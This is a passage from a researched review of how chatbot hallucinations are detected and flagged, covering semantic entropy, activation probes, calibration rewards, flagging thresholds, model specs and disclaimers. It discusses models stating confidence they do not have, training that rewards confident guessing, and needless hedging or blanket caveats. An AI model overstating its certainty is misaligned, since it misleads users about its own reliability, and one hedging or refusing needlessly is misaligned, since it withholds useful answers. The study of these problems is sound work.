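A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) give the example of "Lionel Messi is a", after which "footballer" is far more likely than "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally likely, and the one the model picks may well be wrong.

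A system can score a sentence by computing −log *p* for each token, where *p* is the token's probability, and using either the average or the largest value. The largest value makes sense for the sentence about the Danish trial, because most of its words are easy to predict and only a few details are invented.

Manakul and colleagues tested both versions on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. On a ranking measure where a random order scores 73 out of 100, the average scored 83 and the largest value scored 88. The results were noticeably worse when they took the probabilities from a different, openly available model, as one would have to with a closed chatbot, and close to random with some substitutes.

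Low probability can also reflect phrasing. Farquhar and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability even though they give the same answer. A model may therefore appear uncertain even when nearly all of the probability goes to one answer. Long replies can be worded in more ways, which may be one reason word probabilities do worse on them than on short trivia answers.

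### Confidence the model states when asked

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes little compute and works with any chatbot. However, training rewards confident guesses, and the model generates the percentage just as it generates its answers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right. The probabilities these models assign to their words separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better.

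Larger models still have this problem on hard factual questions. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, asked five commercial models each question 50 times. They compared the average stated confidence with the share of answers that agreed. These are the results for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

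| Model | Answers correct | Calibration error of stated confidence | Calibration error of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 23% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Across three sets of questions, agreement was better calibrated of the two in 12 of 15 comparisons. But its error on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was at least 0.44 for every model.

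Newer models have done much better on other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reported median calibration errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 when the models labelled texts. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most models from June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. However, its confidence was only 8.5 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, which makes it a weak basis for a flag.

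Some of the improvement may come from easier tasks, since high confidence does little harm to calibration when most answers are right. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions that no model could answer from memory, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 families by the squared gap between confidence and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Guessing among four options with 25 percent confidence every time would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The test had only 200 questions, all multiple-choice.

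The same percentage can also mean different things from different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested how well models read charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98 percent confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84 percent. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97 percent of the time but stated only 89 percent confidence on average. A developer who switches models therefore has to fit the correction curve again.

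### Agreement among repeated answers

A model should give the same answer each time if it has learned a fact, but its guesses should vary. SelfCheckGPT samples 20 more replies to the same request and uses a language model to check whether each one supports a given sentence from the original. The sentence's score is the share of replies that do not support it. On the GPT-3 passages, this method scored 93 on the ranking measure, compared with 83 or 88 for word probabilities. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples. The scores' correlation with human ratings of whole passages was 0.76 with four samples and 0.78 with 20.

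Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues tested, turns disagreement into a number. It samples about ten answers and groups those with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. It then computes

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. The full version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. A simpler version counts answers, so it works with closed models, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

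Suppose a system asks the model ten times what the Danish trial found. Six answers say that people fell asleep 31 percent faster, three say 17 percent, and one says there was no difference. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and with natural logarithms the sum is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 \approx 0.90$$

The unit is the nat. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, even if the model worded them differently, and ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30.

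Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing takes judgment. In one test, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups, so it wrongly reported doubt.

A long reply needs more steps, because a new reply may cover different facts in a different order. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the entropy across each claim's questions. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true, but a reply with 23 claims would need at least 69 extra answers.

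On short questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings. Later tests found lower scores for semantic entropy. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports scores for GPT-4.1 ranging from 0.45 on school mathematics to 0.75 on trivia. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached 0.60, while combining it with 30 other signals reached 0.82. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four small open models, and semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering.

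Differences in set-up probably explain part of the decline. Farquhar and colleagues withheld background passages so that the models would invent more, and they drew ten samples. Li and colleagues drew five and included tasks where the model worked from a supplied text. Semantic entropy suits questions on which a model makes up a different answer each time, but chatbots also make other kinds of mistakes. Li and colleagues also found that no family of detectors was always best, though using a model's stated confidence generally worked less well than comparing its repeated answers.

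### Probes that read internal activations

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. A probe is a small classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers tend to accompany errors. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of error.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while a model is still writing. To create the training data, they used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label each detail in long answers as supported or not. They then gave each token the label of the detail it belonged to. The trained probes run without web search, although labelling their training data required many searches.

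A stronger version adds small trainable parts (adapters) to the model itself, which can slightly change what the model writes. The table gives the AUROC for each method on answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
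| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical column is the most encouraging for a case like the magnesium reply, because the probes were not trained on those questions. But the labels are imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process caught 81 percent of them and wrongly marked 16 percent of the unchanged details.

Even the better probe would produce many false flags. When set to flag 10 percent of the genuine details in long factual answers, it caught 72 percent of the invented ones. If a reply contained 50 names, dates and figures, five of them invented, the probe would on average catch three or four of the five and wrongly flag four or five of the others, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use.

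False flags become a bigger problem as models improve, because they continue while real errors become rarer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught. Its probe scored 0.76 overall, but only 0.40 on text from two models that made errors in about 10 percent of their answers.

Probes are fast once trained. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured probe times of 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds to write the answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single answer instead of repeated samples.

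Outsiders cannot read the activations of a closed chatbot, but they can feed its text to an open model and probe that model's activations instead. *Grounding Probes* takes this approach. Obeso and colleagues also tried it, and their probes' AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on another model's text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacks the information needed to detect the errors.

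### Errors that show no doubt

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy is not designed to detect wrong answers that a model repeats consistently, such as common misconceptions it has learned. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using wrong answers that a model had repeated in all of 15 further samples. On these, semantic entropy had an AUROC of between 0.36 and 0.54, often worse than chance (0.5), compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied.

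The other signals also lost accuracy on repeated errors, though probes held up best, at 0.75 to 0.86 when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of question. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. The models in that study are now old, but the results from Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest the same pattern. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6's answers agreed with each other 84 percent of the time but were right 48 percent of the time.

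One invented claim can also make the next harder to detect. Once a reply has mentioned an invented 2021 Danish trial, a sample size and a percentage are natural things to write next. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower for inventions that immediately followed another than for the first in a run. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters. If the pattern holds for larger ones, a system that detects doubt about the trial's existence should also flag the figures that depend on it, even if their entropy is low.

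Probes trained on names and dates may also miss false links between real things, and Obeso and colleagues note that many errors are of this kind. If the reply had credited the 31 percent figure to the real trial by Schuster and colleagues, the names would have been genuine and the probe might not have flagged them. Illingworth observes that chatbots now overstate real sources more often than they invent them, so this weakness will probably matter more over time.

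### Adding outside evidence

Manakul and colleagues tested what outside text adds by replacing SelfCheckGPT's 20 repeated replies with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and asking the same question about each sentence. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The gain was larger on the harder task of finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly invented, where the ranking score rose from 53 to 65. This is a favourable test, because the checker did not have to find the right article itself.

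A second model can supply some independent evidence without a search. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. When Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's activations, the AUROC on repeated errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93. Two models can still share a misconception, particularly a popular one.

Internal signals are most useful when a search is inconclusive. If a search finds no Danish trial and the model describes a different one each time it is asked, the model most likely invented it. If the search finds nothing but the model's answer never changes, the claim may be an obscure truth or a repeated error, and the reminder should say only that the search found no support. When a good source contradicts the model, the system should normally trust the source, however consistent the model's answers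 are, which is how it would catch the old claim about the Great Wall of China.

Internal signals can also reduce the number of searches, as they do in EAVer, but the system may then never look up a false claim that the model repeats with high confidence. A cautious system would therefore look up any claim that could affect someone's health or money, even when the signals indicate high confidence.

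Unlike a confidence score, a search can also give the user a page to open. Sánchez argues that each claim should come with a "receipt", a link to the specific evidence behind it, because users can check it before acting on an answer. A label of "95 percent confident" next to the food sentence might be perfectly calibrated, but the NIH fact sheet would show the magnesium user which foods contain magnesium and the source of that information.

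## Deciding when to flag a claim, and training models to do it

The system can use a search or an internal signal to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, but it must still decide whether to interrupt the user.

### When a flag is worth showing

Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true. Flagging a false claim has a benefit $B$, such as sparing the user a wasted purchase. Flagging a true claim has a cost $C$, such as a few minutes of pointless checking or good advice ignored. On average, a flag does more good than harm when

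$$(1-p)B > pC$$

Rearranging this gives a threshold. The system should flag the claim when

$$p < \frac{B}{B+C}$$

Suppose the magnesium user also takes a prescription medicine, and the reply states that the two are safe together. If that is false, the user could come to harm. If it is true, a flag leads to one unnecessary call to a pharmacist. If $B$ is 19 times $C$, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent, so even a claim with a 90 percent chance of being true gets a flag.

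Suppose the reply states that almonds contain more magnesium than walnuts. A user who wrongly believes this loses almost nothing, while a flag adds clutter and may cast doubt on the rest of the reply. If $C$ is four times $B$, the threshold is 20 percent, so a claim with the same 90 percent estimate isn't flagged. Nobody can measure $B$ and $C$ exactly, but a developer could group claims into a few levels by their stakes and set a threshold for each level.

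The rule only works if $p$ is well calibrated. The small forecasting model described earlier was right 70 percent of the time when its stated confidence was 93 percent. With a threshold of 80 percent, a system that used the stated confidence as $p$ would flag none of these claims, when it should flag all of them.

$B$ also depends on whether users act on the flag. If only half act on the flag about the medicine, $B$ falls from 19 to 9.5 times $C$, and the threshold drops to about 90 percent. The wording "I have not checked this" is accurate even when the claim is true, so it damages the chatbot's credibility less than "this is probably wrong", but it is easier to ignore.

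The rule applies to one claim at a time, so it leaves out some effects that a flag has on the rest of the reply. Ten flags in a reply compete for the user's attention, and flagging some sentences may make the others look verified.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a reply contains 20 claims, and a detector catches 80 percent of the false ones and clears 90 percent of the true ones. This detector would be slightly better than the best probe that Obeso and colleagues built. The table shows the average result per reply for a model that gets 10 percent of its claims wrong and for one that gets 2 percent wrong.

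| | 10% of claims wrong | 2% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 2 | 0.4 |
| True claims | 18 | 19.6 |
| Flags on false claims | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Flags on true claims | 1.8 | 1.96 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 14% |

The better model makes 80 percent fewer errors, but flags fall by only a third, from 3.4 to about 2.3 per reply. Nearly all of the remaining flags come from the detector's mistakes on true claims, which are now more numerous.

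At these rates, flagging the less accurate model's claims does more good than harm overall if $B$ is at least 1.1 times $C$. For the better model, $B$ has to be more than six times $C$. Flags on an accurate model therefore make sense mainly for high-stakes claims, unless the detector also improves. To keep 47 percent of flags correct on the better model, the detector would have to leave about 98 percent of true claims unflagged, instead of 90 percent.

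Part of the problem comes from reusing the previous model's correction curve, which keeps the rate of flagging close to the old one. A calibrated probability accounts for how rare errors are, so when a model improves, most of its claims should rise above the threshold and lose their flags.

A user who checks seven flagged claims and finds six of them true has good reason to stop checking. That user may then ignore a more important flag, such as one on a claim about medicine. Removing some flags, starting with those on low-stakes claims, might make users pay more attention to the rest, since people who rarely see flags are less used to ignoring them.

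Chatbots already add hedges such as "I think" without any detector, but these are poor flags. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges on 24.7 percent of wrong answers and 11.1 percent of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40.2 percent, so the lack of a hedge offered little reassurance. The 64 percent figure is high mainly because the models got so many questions wrong. If a model hedged right and wrong answers at the same rates but got only 2 percent of its answers wrong, about 4 percent of its hedged answers would be wrong.

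### Making a wrong answer cost more than no answer

Developers can train a model to choose better when to express doubt. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", so training encourages guessing.

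Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in the tests developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale, on which "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer with invented details. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests reward guessing. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive either, because the tests still reward guessing when the search fails.

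Their remedy resembles exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, as India's JEE has done. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3), and 9 points for 90 percent. With the 75 percent threshold, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points when the model's confidence is 80 percent and -0.6 points when it is 60 percent.

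This is the flagging rule in another form. Declining to answer saves $B = t/(1-t)$ points if the answer would have been wrong and gives up $C = 1$ point if it would have been right, so $B/(B+C) = t$.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies such a penalty to commercial products that answer questions from a collection of documents. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and declining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only at 80 percent confidence or more. Suppose one product answers all of 100 questions and gets 85 right, while another answers 70, gets 67 right and declines the rest. The first product has the higher ordinary accuracy, 85 percent to 67 percent. With the penalty, the first averages 0.25 points per question and the second averages 0.55.

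The products in that evaluation do not receive the scoring rule, so the evaluation measures how cautious they are by default. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, because one model can then adapt to every threshold and be best at each. An evaluator could test this by raising the threshold and checking whether the model declines more questions and makes fewer errors. Both approaches are useful for reminders, because most users will never state a threshold, but the company running a pharmacy's chatbot might want to.

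*TruthRL* (2025) builds a similar reward into training. The usual reward in its comparison gives −1 for both a wrong answer and declining to answer, so the model has no reason to prefer either. *TruthRL* raises the reward for declining to 0. Training compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Declining therefore becomes more common when none of the responses is right, because it scores best, and less common when at least one is right, because that answer scores higher. The experiments showed both trends, which means that the model was learning when to decline rather than just declining more often.

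If a model gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, answering is worthwhile whenever its confidence is above 50 percent. That threshold is reasonable for trivia but much too low for claims about medicines, so a developer would need a larger penalty or separate thresholds for different kinds of question.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

"I don't know" withholds the answer entirely, and a reminder usually has to accompany an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer, write a short analysis of how uncertain it is, and then state its confidence as a number $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

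$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues used to test models. A confident wrong answer receives −1, while a wrong answer with 20 percent confidence loses only 0.04.

The reward works because of how it averages out. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

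$$2pq - q^2$$

which is largest when $q = p$. Suppose the model's answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. Stating 60 percent earns 0.36 on average, stating 90 percent earns 0.27, and stating 100 percent earns 0.20. With $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

A model can't increase its reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. That earns exactly 0, which is less than $p^2$ for any answer with some chance of being right. If the reward used the logarithm of the stated probability instead of the squared term, a sincere answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average. The wrong answer would still earn 0, so the model could learn to give it.

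Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Training | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, other sets | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
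|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the squared term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On questions like those in training, the new reward almost eliminated calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Rewarding only right answers made calibration on the other question sets worse than before training, which supports the concern that ordinary training encourages overconfidence.

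The results on other sets are a useful improvement but not good enough for flagging high-stakes claims. With an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy, a chatbot could not reliably apply a 95 percent threshold to questions unlike its training data. The model is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may transfer the skill better, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

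Later work varies the reward and the unit of text it covers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the squared-error reward with one based on entropy and compares the two on trivia and school mathematics. A model trained with the entropy-based reward learns to match a graded measure of its own uncertainty, whereas the squared-error reward gives it only a right-or-wrong signal for each answer.

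A single percentage is of little use for a reply like the one about magnesium, which contains both a well-established fact about food and an invented trial. *Think Through Uncertainty* therefore trains a model to reason about its uncertainty, divide a long answer into claims, and attach a confidence to each. It reports that this makes long answers more factual. A system could compare each confidence with the threshold for that claim, so that it hedges the claim about the trial but not the one about nuts and seeds.

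### Instructions, training and separate checkers

The easiest way to get a chatbot to express doubt is to ask for it in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. A developer can change these in minutes and set a different level of caution for each product. But an instruction doesn't make the model better at detecting its own errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This was one question to a model from 2025, and newer models probably follow such instructions better, but it shows the weakness of relying on a model to judge what it knows.

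A separate checker can add hedges after the chatbot writes its reply. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) samples several answers, keeps one from the largest group of answers that agree, and estimates a confidence for it. It adjusts this estimate with a correction curve, looks up hedging phrases that fit the corrected figure, and uses a language model to rewrite the answer with them. Of the confidence signals tested, semantic uncertainty improved calibration most on all three sets of questions. It measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

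An editor like this works with a closed chatbot that its user cannot retrain, and developers can update the editor separately. A checker that also searches the web can supply evidence that the chatbot lacks. However, each reply takes longer and costs more, and rewriting may change a claim's meaning along with its tone. For example, "magnesium may reduce the time to fall asleep" and "magnesium reduces the time to fall asleep in some people" express different kinds of doubt, so an editor that replaces one with the other will introduce an error.

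Damani and colleagues directly compared a chatbot trained to state its own confidence with a separate confidence model, which was as large as the chatbot and saw both the question and the answer. The separate model's calibration error was only slightly higher (0.07 against 0.03 on familiar questions, and 0.24 against 0.21 on unfamiliar ones). The trained chatbot was clearly better at ranking answers on unfamiliar questions, and it didn't need a second large model.

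A developer could combine the three methods by training the model to express doubt by default, using the system prompt to set the level of caution for a product, and keeping the slow search-based checker for claims about health or money. The checker is the only one of the three that can catch an error the model repeats with full confidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives a rule of thumb that the model should mention doubt whenever it would, or should, influence what the user does. The model should consider how uncertain it is and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The flagging rule uses the same considerations, but with numbers.

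The Model Spec also ranks five outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The gap between the two right answers is the loss from a needless hedge, $C$, and the gap between the two wrong answers is the benefit of a justified one, $B$. OpenAI gives only the order, but suppose the outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −4 points. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a plain answer is worth $5p - 4$ on average and a hedged answer $1.8p - 1$. With these values, the model should answer plainly when it is more than 94 percent sure, hedge between 56 and 94 percent, and decline to answer below that.

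Most of the advice concerns wording. The model should normally use ordinary phrases such as "I think" or "if my information is up to date" and give percentages only on request. It should also round uncertain numbers. For example, it may answer a question about extinctions in the last ice age with "over 100 species", but "127 species" is a violation. If much of a reply is uncertain, a qualifier can go beside the relevant part or at the end.

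The examples also penalise needless doubt. In one, the user asks for the MD5 hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials. Giving the correct hash without a hedge is rated fully acceptable, but putting "If I remember correctly" before it is rated as having "minor issues". If the user asks for the hash of "gremlin", a much rarer word, the model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. In another example, the user asks why one company wants to buy another. Vaguely replying that it is all speculation counts as a violation. The preferred reply describes what reports suggest and explains the uncertainty by noting that neither company has confirmed it.

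The Model Spec gives these rules on uncertainty the lowest of its five levels of authority, below instructions from developers and users, so a company could ask for a more assertive chatbot. The ban on lying ranks higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

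Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that honesty includes acknowledging doubt or ignorance when relevant and conveying neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. By this standard, hedging a claim that Claude is sure of is also a failure of honesty. The constitution asks for calibration based on evidence, even where this conflicts with an official body's position. This could matter for source referrals, since an official page is often the natural place to send a user. The constitution also condemns answers kept vague to avoid controversy, and says that excessive warnings and caveats make Claude annoying and less useful.

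Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the constitution, describe it as central to Claude's training, but according to its preface, Claude may not always live up to it. OpenAI tested how well its models follow the Model Spec, using 596 prompts and GPT-5 Thinking as the grader (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o complied on 72 percent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 percent. The prompts cover 225 points from the whole document, an average of fewer than three per point, so a high overall score could hide frequent failures on the points about uncertainty.

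### Needless hedging

One objection is that a model rewarded for admitting doubt will hedge everything, since a hedged statement is rarely flatly wrong. Users have already encountered some excessive hedging. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary caveats, and said the change reflected user feedback.

The rewards described above penalise excessive doubt. With a threshold of 80 percent, a model that is 95 percent sure but declines to answer scores 0.75 points less on average than if it had answered. With the squared-error reward, a model that is 95 percent sure but states 60 percent averages 0.78 instead of 0.90. The incentive to hedge everything comes from cruder rewards, such as credit for any caveat, or from a fixed rule that requires one.

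Askell and Carlsmith also suggest that a model trained to follow a fixed rule, such as always recommending professional help on emotional topics even when this doesn't serve the user, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. That attitude could affect its other behaviour. This is their current understanding of training, not an experimental result. If they are right, a chatbot trained to end every health answer with "consult a doctor" could become more evasive elsewhere.

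The objection applies more strongly to a high threshold when the model can only answer or stay silent. If a model is 85 percent sure of each of 100 answers and the threshold is 90 percent, it will withhold about 85 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones, which is a bad trade for most everyday questions. A hedged answer keeps the useful information, so it makes sense to reserve "I don't know" for low confidence and use hedges or flags in the middle range.

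Developers also face pressure to use fewer caveats. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Many developers train a reward model on such ratings and use it to score the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot picks up the raters' preference. A complaint about too many caveats may therefore be justified, or may only reflect a preference for confidence. Removing caveats across the board would satisfy the complaint in either case, but it would also remove some caveats from false claims.

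The figures from *Wrong with Confidence* suggest that the placement of current hedges is a bigger problem than their frequency. The models hedged one in nine of their right answers and left three quarters of their wrong ones unhedged. When a question left out a necessary detail, such as which person or place it meant, only 5.7 percent of the answers noted the gap or stated the model's assumption, and 52 percent were wrong. Stating the assumption would often be more useful than a general hedge, because the user can correct it immediately.

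To tell whether an update has fixed over-hedging, a developer should count hedges on right and wrong answers separately. Cutting hedges on right answers from 11 to 5 percent is an improvement if the rate on wrong answers stays at 25 percent. If that rate also falls, to 11 percent, the chatbot will sound better, but users will lose more than half of the warnings they used to get on wrong answers.

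## General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes

A developer who cannot place hedges accurately can still put the same notice under every reply. ChatGPT's has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A fixed notice needs no claim extraction, search or confidence score, and it costs almost nothing to display. (It can also be an icon, like the one Liao and Sundar tested.)

### What a fixed notice can tell a user

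A newcomer may assume that a chatbot looks up its answers in a checked database, and a fixed notice can correct that assumption. But it can't help anyone choose between two claims, because it appears with right and wrong ones alike. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's claims are wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{notice}) = \frac{P(\text{notice} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{notice})} = \frac{1 \times 0.1}{1} = 0.1$$

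A given claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong with or without the notice. If the detector in the earlier 20-claim example flagged the claim, that chance would be 47 percent.

In the magnesium reply, the notice applies equally to the claims about leafy greens and the Danish trial. "Check important info" leaves users to choose what to check, and they may well think that the sentence with a sample size and a percentage needs checking least. A notice could still improve discernment indirectly if it prompted people to check and they picked the right claims.

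### ChatGPT's notice and a misleading article

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that compared ChatGPT's notice with longer messages, using 1,223 American adults. In the first, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided article that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. A control group instead read an article about a fictional radio host.

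The misleading article carried the byline of either ChatGPT or an invented human author. Some of the people who saw ChatGPT's byline also read one of three messages: ChatGPT's own notice after the article, a 174-word explanation before it of why AI text can be biased or made up, or a passage before it praising AI. After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their trust in AI-generated content and their agreement with seven statements about the theory, both from 0 to 10. The researchers call this agreement "misinformation reliance", although it is closer to a belief than to a decision.

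The second experiment, with 620 new participants, used an article containing seven misleading arguments. One cited an invented professor's finding of a 30 percent increase in innovation and patent filings, similar to the 31 percent in the Danish trial. The explanation was now longer, at 301 words, and included a warning that AI tools invent statistics, quotations and studies. Another group read the article followed by a 77-word correction saying that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarising criticisms of the theory. A further group read both the explanation and the correction.

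| Message | Experiment | General trust in AI content | Reliance on the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's notice | 1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Passage praising AI | 1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Explanation of AI's faults | 1 and 2 | Lower | No significant change |
| Correction of the content | 2 | No significant change | Lower |
| Explanation and correction | 2 | Lower | Lower |

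The evidence that the notice had no effect is stronger for reliance than for trust. The reliance scores were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. For trust, the ratio was only 1.6, so a small effect on trust is still quite possible.

The explanation made people more wary of AI in general, but they still accepted much of what the article said. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers didn't know enough economics to find the flaws. Readers may also have assumed they would notice any misinformation. They could doubt the source without knowing what was wrong with the argument.

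The correction reduced reliance by 0.36 standard deviations and the explanation by 0.25, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that corrections work better than explanations. The two texts together reduced reliance more than either did alone. People who read both ended up about where the control group was, with no statistically detectable influence from the misleading article.

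Participants read a finished article on one topic instead of talking to a chatbot, so the results may not carry over fully to a conversation. All the articles about the theory were misleading, so the experiments can't show whether any of the messages would have made people doubt accurate text.

### Notices on medical advice

In one experiment, a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not make medical students less likely to follow advice attributed to it, although they should be better able than most people to act on a warning about a diagnosis. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, feedback attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could switch. Only one randomly chosen group saw the notice. Students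 changed 15.9 percent of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3 percent without it.

The paper's title overstates its result. The confidence interval is so wide that the notice could have roughly halved or doubled the rate of switching. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people usually give to advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, switching was not clearly a mistake. The trial does show that the notice had no large effect on people who were already cautious.

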